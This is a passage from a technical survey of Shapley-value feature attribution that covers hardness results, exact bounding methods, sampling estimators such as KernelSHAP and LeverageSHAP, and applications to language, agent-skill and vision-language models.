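An older heuristic for trees, the Saabas method, is simpler still because it uses only one order of joining, the order of the splits. Lundberg and colleagues show that, as a result, it can give a feature less credit when the feature matters more. Suppose a risk score is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and each combination of symptoms is equally common, so the average score is 20. If the tree tests fever first, the heuristic gives a patient with both symptoms 20 for fever and 40 for cough. Now suppose the score rises by 10 for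 every patient with a cough, and the new tree tests cough first. The heuristic's credit for cough falls from 40 to 25, while cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

Tree SHAP is exact, but for a different game from the one Lundberg and colleagues said it solved. They presented its value function as the conditional expectation, and Van den Broeck and colleagues give a small counterexample. In a table of six rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The tree splits on the first feature and then on the second. If only the second feature is present and equals 0, two of the three matching rows have a 0 in the first column, so the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 0) should have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Tree SHAP ignores this dependence between the features and gives each output a weight of 1/2, because half of all the rows go each way at the first split.

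Van den Broeck and colleagues add that fixing this would mean losing the speed, because computing the exact conditional values is #P-hard. Sarpong and Commey call the original value function path-dependent and note that its attributions differ from those of the later interventional version when features are correlated.

### Model, value function and data together

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to more models and value functions. In the table below, "fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" covers NP-hardness and similar results. The last entry in the bottom row comes from Van den Broeck and colleagues.

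| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, data as distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Trees and tree ensembles for regression | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensembles for classification | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For the models in the top two rows, interventional values are easy to compute and conditional values are not. The interventional result holds even if the data follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state links neighbouring features. The problem therefore becomes hard when the value function must account for what the present features reveal about the absent ones, not simply when features are dependent. This is a practical reason for software to use interventional values, though it doesn't make them better explanations.

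Exact attribution is easier for regression tree ensembles because the trees' outputs are summed, so additivity applies. It doesn't apply in this way to a classifier that returns the majority vote of its trees. Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact attribution is hard in this case by encoding a logic puzzle, which asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m conditions. They build one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires all m conditions to hold. With an all-zero baseline, the extra feature has a positive share exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Analysts can usually avoid this difficulty by explaining the summed or averaged score instead of the final class.

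*Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds the same divide for generalised additive models, whose Shapley values are easy to compute for regression but hard for classification.

Exact attributions are hard to compute for neural networks even with a single baseline, where each v(S) takes one model run. The proof for sigmoid networks uses voting in a parliament. Suppose three parties have 50, 49 and 1 seats. If the quota is 51, the smallest party can decide a vote by joining the largest, but if the quota is 52, it never can. With many parties, it is hard to tell whether a given party can ever be decisive. A network can simulate such a vote by using the seats as weights and the quota as a threshold, with each party as a feature. Anyone who could compute a feature's exact attribution could then determine whether that party can ever be decisive.

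### Networks with a restricted structure

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) study models that can be written as tensor networks, which are networks of linked tables of numbers. Computing interventional Shapley values is #P-hard for arbitrary tensor networks, but it is tractable if both the model and the data distribution are tensor trains, which are chains with one link per feature, like the one Kim and Lee used for Faith-Shap.

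The algorithm combines four small tables at each link. One comes from the model, one from the data distribution and one from the Shapley weights. The fourth selects either the feature's observed value or a random one. Combining the links amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices. Processors working in parallel can multiply neighbouring pairs, then neighbouring pairs of the results, and so on, so a chain of 1,024 matrices needs ten rounds instead of 1,023 multiplications in a row.

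Decision trees, tree ensembles for regression, linear models and linear recurrent networks can all be converted into tensor trains, so the parallel method also applies to them. But for n features, building the table of Shapley weights in parallel takes a number of processors proportional to n³, or on the order of a billion for 1,000 features. Existing hardware may therefore be unable to finish the work quickly, even though the theorem shows that it divides well among processors.

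The same approach shows which properties make binarized neural networks hard to explain. In these networks, all weights and activations are −1 or +1, and each neuron's output depends on whether enough of its inputs match the signs of its weights. Computing the Shapley values is hard even with only one hidden layer, but it is easier when the network is narrow. Converting the network into a tensor train takes time proportional to Rᵂ, multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, where W is the number of neurons per layer and R is the number of matching inputs a neuron requires. With R = 10, Rᵂ is 100,000 for a width of 5 and 10⁵⁰ for a width of 50. The result could guide the design of networks that are easy to explain, but it offers little help with wide networks that are already trained.

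### Bounding the values of a neural network

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, take a different approach that works on ordinary networks. They borrow techniques from neural network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs. To find the share of feature i, their method proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with all coalitions of the other features in a single group, or branch.
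2. It finds a lower and an upper bound on what feature i adds to any coalition in the branch. To do so, it lets each undecided feature vary between its observed value and its replacement, and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 2u − w) must return between 0 and 2 if u and w are between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies both bounds by the branch's total Shapley weight and adds up the results over all branches. The exact share must lie between the two sums.
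4. It picks branches that contribute most to the gap and splits each of them in two, according to whether some undecided feature is present. It then returns to step 2, and stops working on any branch whose bounds meet.

If s features are settled in a branch and r of them are present, the branch's weight in step 3 is 1/[(s + 1) × C(s, r)], where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. The method therefore never has to list the coalitions in a branch.

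For f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of 0, feature a adds 4 + 6b. Until b is fixed, a's share must be between 4 and 10. Splitting on b gives two branches, each with a weight of 1/2. Feature a adds 4 when b = 0 and 10 when b = 1, so its share is exactly 7.

For a linear model, the upper and lower bounds meet at the first step. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and for these the method can finish once each branch lies within a single linear piece. In the worst case, it still has to keep splitting until every coalition is in its own branch.

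Boetius and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on tabular data, using 100 background rows for the interventional value function. They compared it with a standard program that enumerates all coalitions. The table gives median times for ten inputs per dataset, with a ten-minute limit. "Within 10%" means no share can differ from the midpoint of its bounds by more than 10% of the network's output.

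| Dataset | Coalitions | Enumeration | Within 10% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2²⁰ | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 2²² | Out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Automobile | 2²⁵ | Out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | Out of memory | 49 s | Not reached |
| Annealing | 2³⁸ | Out of memory | 269 s | Not reached |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached |

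The sonar result is impressive for a game with more than 10¹⁸ coalitions, but a margin of 10% of the output is wide for 60 features. If the features shared the output equally, each would receive less than 2%, so the bounds may not be tight enough to show whether a typical share is positive. For one sonar input, a longer run of 400 seconds reduced the margin to 1.13%.

In another test, a network scored how much an image of a handwritten 2 looked like a 4. The players were the squares of an 8 × 8 grid, and the baseline was an image of zeros. There are more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, but the method found the exact shares in 34 seconds because the value function was constant across many coalitions, and the method used bounds to detect this without checking each one. The baseline probably helped, because the network receives the images' black background as zeros, so removing a black square changes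 nothing.

The method failed to produce tight bounds for the hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news datasets, which have 28, 56 and 58 features. Network size doesn't explain these failures, since the lung cancer network had only four neurons in each of its two hidden layers, while the sonar network had 32 in each. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, even with a hidden layer of 32,768 neurons. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the function a network has learned matters more than the network's size. The classifiers for the three failed datasets also had the lowest accuracy on new data, at 25%, 57% and 66%. This may be a coincidence, but irregular functions could plausibly be both less accurate and harder to bound.

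Users can at least recognise a difficult case early, because the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches needed to get within 10% across the tabular networks (r = 0.956 on logarithmic scales).

Exact values also let researchers check approximations on larger games than before. Boetius and colleagues compared three estimators and found LeverageSHAP more accurate than the popular KernelSHAP. A newer estimator, TreeMSR, did well on some networks and badly on others, an inconsistency that earlier tests on tree models had not revealed. None of the estimators matched the exact method's accuracy before running out of memory.

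Their comparison of running times is less convincing. They repeated each estimate 100 times to see how much it varied, and KernelSHAP's 100 runs on the mushroom data took 346 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values. But a single run takes only a few seconds, and few users would repeat it 100 times.

### What hardness means in practice

A hardness result concerns the worst case in a class of models. It rules out a method that is exact and fast for every model in the class, assuming, as is widely believed, that NP-hard and #P-hard problems have no fast algorithms. It doesn't show that any particular trained model is hard to explain, as the results for the sonar and image networks illustrate.

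The hardness proof for logistic regression, for example, needs weights with many digits. Counting the ways to split numbers into two groups with equal sums is easy when the numbers are small, because one can keep a running tally of how many groups reach each possible sum. The same tally gives the average output of a logistic regression whose features are independent bits and whose weights are small multiples of a common unit. With 100 features and weights from 1 to 100, no sum exceeds 10,000, so the tally takes about a million steps instead of going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Shapley values can then be computed from such averages, by the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues. Rounding a real model's weights would usually change its predictions very little, so the hardness of the exact computation may not matter much to its users. *Additive Models Explained* identifies other explanation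 tasks that are hard in general but tractable when the weights are small.

The results justify suspicion of any tool advertised as computing exact Shapley values quickly for every neural network. Such a tool must be approximating, restricting the network or solving a different game, as Tree SHAP did. Switching to a rule that is faster to compute, such as ESENSC, also changes what the attributions mean.

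An exact calculation does not remove the other sources of error. The values in *Verified SHAP* are exact for the 100 background rows that the researchers chose, but another 100 rows would give different values. Computing a share to within 0.1% is of little use when the choice of rows moves it by 5%.

Researchers should measure how hard trained networks are to explain across a large and varied collection, and look for properties that predict, before the calculation starts, how much computation it will take. They should also train narrow or sparse networks alongside ordinary ones to find out how much accuracy people would have to give up for exact explanations.

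## Estimating Shapley values

Most SHAP values are estimates that the software computes from a few hundred or a few thousand coalitions. Their accuracy depends on which coalitions the software evaluates and how it combines their values.

### Sampling the orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of joining, so the simplest estimator averages over a random sample of them. Permutation sampling works like this:

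1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features present, add them one at a time in this order, and evaluate v after each addition.
3. Credit each feature with the change in v when it joins.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Their standard error is the standard deviation of a feature's marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. If the standard deviation is 1, a standard error of 0.01 takes 10,000 orders, and 0.001 takes a million. The number of orders needed doesn't depend on the number of features, but each order takes more model runs when there are more features. With 30 features and 100 rows of data, 10,000 orders take about 29 million model runs, compared with more than 100 billion for the exact calculation.

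The credits from any single order already satisfy efficiency, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

Running each order backwards as well improves the estimate and takes little extra computation. In the example f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, with a baseline of 0, a adds 4 if it joins before b and 10 if it joins after, so an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.3. Averaging one order and its reverse gives exactly (4 + 10)/2 = 7. The average is exact for any game whose interactions involve at most two features, because each member of a pair joins after the other in one of the two orders.

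### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for numbers β₁, …, βₙ such that v(none) plus the β's of the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S). The β's must add up to v(all) − v(none), and each coalition of size s has the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the regression includes every coalition, the β's are exactly the Shapley values, as Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. KernelSHAP draws a sample of coalitions, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and fits the regression to the sample.

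Small and large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the 0.0014 given to a coalition of five. About 39% of KernelSHAP's draws therefore come from 20 of the 1,022 coalitions. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so each coalition weighs more at the extremes, where there are fewer of them.

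The kernel's exact form comes from rearranging that formula. Each v(S) adds v(S)/(s × C(n, s)) to the share of every member of S and subtracts v(S)/((n − s) × C(n, s)) from the share of every non-member. The difference between these two contributions is v(S) × n/(C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), which is the kernel times v(S), apart from a constant factor.

The earlier three-player game illustrates the regression. All six coalitions of one or two players have the same weight. Suppose we evaluate player 1 alone, which gives 7, and players 2 and 3 together, which gives 23. Since the total is 25, the second value implies a share of 2 for player 1, so the regression estimates 4.5, the average of 7 and 2. Player 2 alone and players 1 and 3 together imply shares of 11 and 4 for player 2, so the estimate is 7.5, which leaves 13 for player 3. The true shares are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3, and the regression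 gives them exactly once we add the last two coalitions.

Covert and Lee (2021) studied KernelSHAP's bias and variance in *Improving KernelSHAP*. KernelSHAP's solution depends on how often features are present together and on the average output when each is present. The method estimates both from the same sample, which makes its bias hard to analyse. Covert and Lee built a version that calculates the first quantity exactly from the sampling probabilities and is provably unbiased.

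The unbiased version was less accurate than the original in 250 runs on one prediction from census data. Nearly all the error of both versions was variance, and the original had much less of it and almost no bias. A model without interactions shows why. For such a model, the random errors in the two quantities cancel in the original version but not in the unbiased one, and the original returns the exact shares as soon as it has enough different coalitions.

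### Why pairs of coalitions help

Covert and Lee also proposed evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. This greatly reduced the error, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(complement of S)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(complement of S)]/2. The Shapley values of the even part are all zero, so it only adds noise, and sampling in pairs separates it from the odd part.

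In the running example, the odd part is −6 with neither feature, 1 with only a, −1 with only b and 6 with both. Feature a adds 7 and feature b adds 5 whichever joins first, so no sampling error remains.

### LeverageSHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace them with leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression. Calculating these scores for 2ⁿ coalitions would normally be infeasible, but they prove that a coalition of size s has a score of 1/C(n, s). LeverageSHAP can therefore pick a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. It also samples coalitions in pairs, never draws the same coalition twice, and reweights the sample so that the regression still targets the Shapley values.

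The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − δ, the squared error is at most ε × γ × (the sum of the squared Shapley values). Achieving this requires on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations. The factor γ measures how badly the best additive approximation fits the game. It is zero for a model without interactions and large for a model dominated by them. In Musco and Witter's experiments, the errors grew with γ.

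In a test on crime data with 101 features, using ten evaluations per feature, plain KernelSHAP had an average relative squared error of 0.118, compared with 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. The square roots of these figures correspond to errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the true Shapley values. Most of the improvement came from techniques that the optimised KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP share. Pairing alone reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

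KernelSHAP initially had no comparable guarantee, but *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes on the order of n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations than LeverageSHAP.

### Correcting a learned model

Both regressions approximate the game with a sum of single-feature effects. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) allow a more flexible approximation. Their TreeMSR method trains boosted decision trees to predict v(S) from the set of features present. The trees' predictions define a game g whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. By additivity, the Shapley values of v are those of g plus those of the leftover game v −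 g, so the method uses sampling only to estimate the Shapley values of v − g.

For the leftover game, it uses the rearranged formula above, in which each evaluation counts towards every feature's share. That formula is very noisy when applied directly to v, because the variance depends on the squared size of v(S). Adding 1,000 to the value of every coalition, for example, would leave the Shapley values unchanged but add enough noise to overwhelm the estimate. After the subtraction, the variance depends on the squared error of the trees instead.

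The trees fit their own training data too closely, so residuals computed on that data would be too small. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, train the trees on nine and estimate the correction on the tenth, then rotate through the parts. This makes the estimates unbiased. Skipping the split was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster but typically increased the error by a factor of 1.8.

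The correction matters because the trees can rarely represent a game exactly. *ShaplEIG* (2026) points out that without the correction, estimates from trees don't generally converge to the true values, however many coalitions one evaluates.

### Fourier representations

In *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, Morales (2025) assumes independent features and writes the model as a sum of terms. Each term depends on a particular set of features and averages to zero over any one of them. It contributes equally to the Shapley values of those features, as in the earlier product of zero-mean features.

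Suppose a and b are independent fair bits. Let α be +1 when a = 1 and −1 when a = 0, and define β the same way for b. The example is then f = 14.5 + 3.5α + 2.5β + 1.5αβ. At a = b = 1, a receives 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 and b receives 3.25. These add up to 7.5, the difference between the output of 22 and the average of 14.5.

If a model has only a few large terms, the sum is short. Morales shows that the error from dropping the others is at most the simplified model's root-mean-square error times a factor that depends on the dropped terms. In the example, dropping the term 1.5αβ changes a's share by 0.75, which equals the bound. With many features, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For 20 fair bits, dropping every term with more than two features gives a factor of about 75.

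Other methods, such as SPEX, expand the value function over coalitions instead. With a baseline of 0, the example's coefficients were −3.5 for a, −2.5 for b and 1.5 for the pair. The shares are −2 times the single coefficients, which gives 7 for a and 5 for b. The pair's coefficient drops out because its term has the same value when both features are present as when neither is, so it adds nothing to the total being divided. The coefficient of every other set with an even number of features drops out for the same reason.

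Fumagalli and colleagues propose OddSHAP, an estimator that fits coefficients only for sets with an odd number of features. It finds the largest coefficients with boosted trees, as ProxySPEX does, then estimates them by regression. Unlike the trees alone, it approaches the exact Shapley values as the number of evaluations approaches 2ⁿ.

### Owen sampling

Suppose every other player joins a coalition independently with probability t, and let eᵢ(t) be player i's expected marginal contribution to it. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed that the Shapley value is the integral of eᵢ(t) from t = 0 to 1, which is its average over that range. In the example with a baseline of 0, a adds 4 + 6t on average, which averages 7 over t. Owen sampling estimates the Shapley value by drawing random coalitions at several values of t and averaging player i's marginal contributions.

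*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) adapts Owen sampling to cases where every evaluation requires retraining a model. The method uses 11 or 21 values of t and calculates the results at t = 0 and t = 1 exactly. Between these values, it favours very small and very large coalitions. There are few of these, and the same ones are used for every feature, so the method can store and reuse their values.

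The method achieves this saving but doesn't estimate the Shapley value. Liu and colleagues prove that it is an unbiased estimator of a different semi-value, which gives extra weight to the smallest and largest coalitions, so averaging repeated runs would converge on that semi-value.

Liu and colleagues judged the method by removing the top-ranked features one at a time, retraining the model and measuring how fast its performance fell. On a concrete-strength dataset with 15 features, the method scored 0.5319 in 15 seconds, while the exact Shapley values scored 0.5320 and took over 11 minutes. On census data it scored 0.0732, above the 0.0700 of the exact values. No estimate can be more accurate than the exact values, so this test measures how useful the rankings are rather than how accurate the estimates are. They acknowledge this difference, noting that the exact Shapley ranking was the best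 in only one of the four settings where they could compute it.

### Equal numbers of evaluations

The table shows each estimator's squared error as a multiple of LeverageSHAP's, so lower is better. The first results column averages eight datasets from tests by Witter and colleagues, with 40 evaluations per feature. The other columns come from Fumagalli and colleagues, with about 100 evaluations per feature. FourierSHAP is an earlier method that fits a small number of Fourier terms. The Owen method is missing because Liu and colleagues didn't measure its distance from the Shapley values.

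| Estimator | Eight datasets | Text, 14 players | Image, 16 players | Cancer, 30 players | Crime, 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 3.2 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.9 | – | – | – | – |
| LeverageSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TreeMSR | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| FourierSHAP | – | 250 | 140 | 2,400 | 250 |
| OddSHAP | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

LeverageSHAP beats permutation sampling in every test, and OddSHAP beats LeverageSHAP in every test. TreeMSR is less predictable. On a cancer dataset that both teams used, TreeMSR's error was about a third of LeverageSHAP's in one team's test and nine times LeverageSHAP's in the other's. Boetius and colleagues, who did not help develop these estimators, also found uneven results. Witter and colleagues report that TreeMSR does worse than KernelSHAP when there are few evaluations.

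These comparisons deserve some caution because each new method did best in its inventors' own paper, and Witter is an author of LeverageSHAP, TreeMSR and OddSHAP. The differences may also matter less than the ratios make it seem. At 40 evaluations per feature, the average errors are about 4% of the size of the true shares for permutation sampling, 3% for KernelSHAP and 1% for TreeMSR, so a reader would often draw the same conclusion from all three.

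Estimators that use the same number of evaluations can also take different amounts of time. *ShaplEIG* fits a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction of v(S), then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the shares. This uses evaluations very efficiently, but choosing the coalitions can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits only the odd part of the game and updates the model less often, which makes choosing coalitions up to 1,634 times faster. On average, it beats estimators with a fixed sampling plan in the same total time if one evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For a small tabular model that runs in microseconds, a simpler estimator with more samples is likely better.

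### FastSHAP

All these estimators repeat their computation for every prediction. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a second neural network to output the scores directly, an approach called amortised estimation. Each training step takes an input and a random coalition S, adds up the network's scores for the features in S, and penalises the squared difference between that sum and v(S) − v(none). This is KernelSHAP's regression fitted to all inputs at once, so training needs no exact Shapley values. After training, each explanation takes a single run of the second network.

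FastSHAP moves the computation to training. If training took 100 million evaluations and LeverageSHAP needed 4,000 per prediction, FastSHAP would need fewer evaluations overall only after 25,000 explanations. A bank that explains every decision could plausibly reach that number, but a researcher studying a few cases would not.

Errors are also harder to notice with FastSHAP. Rerunning an inaccurate sampling estimator gives visibly different scores, but FastSHAP returns the same scores every time, even for an unusual input on which its network is badly wrong. Checking that the scores add up to the correct total doesn't reveal these errors, because FastSHAP can satisfy efficiency by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. Users can compare some of its scores, preferably including some for unusual inputs, with those from a long run of a sampling estimator.

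### Three kinds of error

Users of SHAP can easily confuse sampling error with two other problems. The running example has all three.

Sampling error comes from evaluating only some coalitions or orders. With a baseline of 0, the estimate of a's share varies around 7, and sampling more orders brings it closer to 7.

An error in the value function means the game is wrong for the analyst's purpose. Suppose the analyst wants to compare the prediction with the average case, where a and b are fair bits. The correct share for a is then 4.25. With a baseline of 0, sampling a million orders would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number, 7.

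Switching to the interventional value function fixes this but makes the result depend on the background rows. With a single background row, a's share is 7, 0, 10 or 0, depending on which of the four combinations of bits the row contains. With 100 random rows, the average has a standard error of about 0.44, even if the analyst evaluates every coalition. Halving this error takes four times as many rows. Errors in the estimated distributions have a similar effect on conditional values.

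An error of interpretation occurs when a reader mistakes a correct share for something else. For example, a reader might think a share of 7 means that the output would fall by 7 if *a* became 0. It would fall by 10, from 22 to 12.

Sampling more coalitions reduces only the sampling error. A narrow confidence interval around a SHAP value usually accounts only for this error, not for how much the value would vary if someone retrained the model.

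### Judging an estimator without exact values

Researchers usually test estimators on models whose exact Shapley values they can compute, such as small games and tree ensembles. Testing on tree ensembles favors estimators built from trees, such as TreeMSR. In the comparison by Witter and colleagues, the models with 30 or more features were all random forests, and on one of those datasets TreeMSR's error was about 280 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's. Exact values for larger neural networks, like those from Verified SHAP, make a fairer test.

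Another option is a very long run of an estimator that converges to the right values. Covert and Lee obtained their reference values this way. Such reference values still have some error, so they can't be used to compare estimators that are more accurate than they are.

For a single explanation, users can estimate the variance. Permutation sampling supplies a standard error directly. Covert and Lee showed how to estimate KernelSHAP's variance while it runs. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the user can also forecast how many more are needed. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) uses the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the evaluated coalitions and measures how much the results vary. None of these methods detects bias. For example, the Owen method of Liu and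 colleagues could give almost identical answers in every run that are all far from the Shapley value.

Researchers who didn't develop any of these estimators should compare them on trained neural networks whose exact Shapley values are known, first with equal numbers of model evaluations and then with equal total time. Software should separately report the sampling error and the error from the choice of background rows, so users know which to reduce. Tests of FastSHAP and similar methods should focus on unusual inputs, where their errors are probably largest and hardest to notice.

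## Deep networks and language models

Unlike data tables, images and texts have no ready-made features, and a language model returns text rather than the number a tabular model usually returns. To compute Shapley values, an analyst has to decide which parts of the input are the players, how to remove them and how to turn the output into a number.

### Choosing the players

The smallest players are pixels in an image and tokens in a text, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A 224-by-224 photograph has more than 50,000 pixels, and removing one rarely changes the output. Analysts therefore tend to group pixels into regions, and tokens into words or sentences. A player can also be a whole document, or one step in the instructions for an AI agent.

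Grouping the input into different players changes the scores. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if the prompt contains both "Marie" and "New York City". If each word is a player, the answer depends on four players jointly, so each receives 1/4 and "New York City" receives 3/4 in total. If each phrase is a player, each receives 1/2. Using tokens as players is riskier than using words, because language models split rare words into more pieces. If a rare name takes up four tokens and the other necessary fact takes up one, the name receives 4/5 of the credit.

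Such differences would matter if people were paid according to the scores. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) proposes that AI search services pay writers in this way for the documents they summarise. In the paper's experiment, a language model answered 48 queries about Amazon products by summarising the eight most relevant reviews. The value of a coalition of reviews was the quality of a summary based on those reviews alone, as rated by a language model. Dividing the value equally among the reviews gave shares that differed from the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and dividing it according to relevance to the query gave shares that differed by more than 30%.

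To reduce the number of summaries, Ye and Yoganarasimhan group reviews with similar text, treat each group as one player and divide its share equally among its members. This is harmless if each fact adds to the summary's value separately, but not if the facts depend on one another. Suppose a summary is useful only if it combines a fact from review A with a fact that reviews B and C both contain. As in the earlier game with a duplicated column, the exact shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Grouping B and C changes them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which cuts the payment for A by a quarter.

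In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, files of written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a kind of task. The players were blocks of instructions in three skills, for filling in offer letters, parsing dialogues and repairing factory schedules. Each skill had only 9 to 11 blocks, so they could run the agent with every combination, up to 2,048 per skill. A coalition's value was the proportion of three test tasks that the agent completed.

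Blocks that connected a condition to a concrete action tended to score highest. For example, code specifying when the agent should consider a different machine had a share of 0.116. Background information scored low, and a remark about Microsoft Word's spell-check and file structure had a share of −0.019.

With only three tasks, small shares like this one mean little. In a skill with ten blocks, the agent's result without any instructions has a weight of 1/10 in every block's share. If the agent had completed one more task without instructions, every share would have been 0.033 lower.

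Liu and colleagues also removed blocks in order of their scores, and success fell fastest when they used the Shapley ranking. However, they measured success as the average over all coalitions without the removed blocks, which draws on the same kind of data as the Shapley values. By definition, this average falls most at the first removal if the block removed has the highest Banzhaf value. The test therefore doesn't show that the ranking would hold for new tasks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that when steps depend on one another, as on an assembly line, a high share may only mean that the process can't skip that step.

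### Removing words and pixels

In the earlier review, "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word, leaves a visible gap. A model trained to fill such gaps may predict the word, while other models may have been trained without the symbol. Deletion and masking therefore define different games, and neither avoids off-distribution inputs. A coalition of "her" and "to", for instance, doesn't resemble any review.

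A model may treat a black patch in an image as a dark object, so the patch isn't neutral either. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of removing parts of an image in a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models sometimes ignore the image and give the answer that would usually be right, such as "yellow" for a banana of another colour.

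The players were the tokens of the question and regions of the image, usually about 16 of them. Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible answers when it sees only the text, and let q(S) be its probabilities when only coalition S is present. The value function is

v(S) = KL(p, q(none)) − KL(p, q(S)),

where the KL divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero if they are the same. A positive share means that a player pulls the model toward its text-only answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the shares into a score for language prior bias,

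LPB = T − [ln(1 + e^(−V)) − ln 2],

where T is the average share of the question tokens and V is the average share of the image regions. LPB is low if the image pulls the model away from its text-only answer.

If an analyst removes the whole image but keeps the question, the model should give its text-only answer. For 100 questions, the table shows how far each method's result was from that answer, and the average LPB for right and wrong answers. Attention masking prevents the model from using a token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

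| Replacement for removed image parts | Distance from text-only answer | LPB, right answers | LPB, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attention masking) | 0.37 | −0.41 | 0.18 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.66 | −0.15 |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 | −0.47 | 0.03 |
| Black patches | 2.72 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| Blurred patches | 3.14 | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| Grey patches | 3.27 | −0.52 | −0.03 |

The average LPB for wrong answers is positive with some methods and negative with others, so the sign of the score isn't reliable. Comparisons between questions are safer, because the ranking of questions by LPB was nearly the same across all six methods and across versions with 12 to about 71 image regions. Attention masking seems the best choice here, but it requires access to the model's internals, and people who use a commercial model through its public interface can usually only edit the input.

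The main test covered nine models and 842 questions about images that contradict common sense. In the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB, 96% were right, compared with 15% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time. For one of the models, that rate was only 63% and 64% on two datasets that were more ordinary, where chance is 50%.

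The first result follows partly from the benchmark's design. Its questions have two possible answers, and the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a model that sticks to it will usually be wrong too. By the efficiency property, the shares add up to v(all), which measures whether the full input moves the model toward its text-only answer. Computing v(all) takes three model runs and doesn't require Shapley values. The result therefore supports the choice of payoff more than the use of Shapley values to divide it.

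Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also trained eight models to reduce LPB. Benchmark accuracy averaged 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without LPB, and seven of the eight models improved. This is better evidence that LPB measures something useful, especially because the training questions came from another dataset. But the training treated the whole text and the whole image as two players, so the results provide little evidence about the scores of individual tokens.

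In another experiment, they searched for a short instruction that lowered LPB for each of 374 questions that a model had answered wrongly. The instructions they found corrected 113 answers, while a fixed instruction corrected 7. Each question had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrected it. The same search should therefore also be run on questions that the model had answered correctly.

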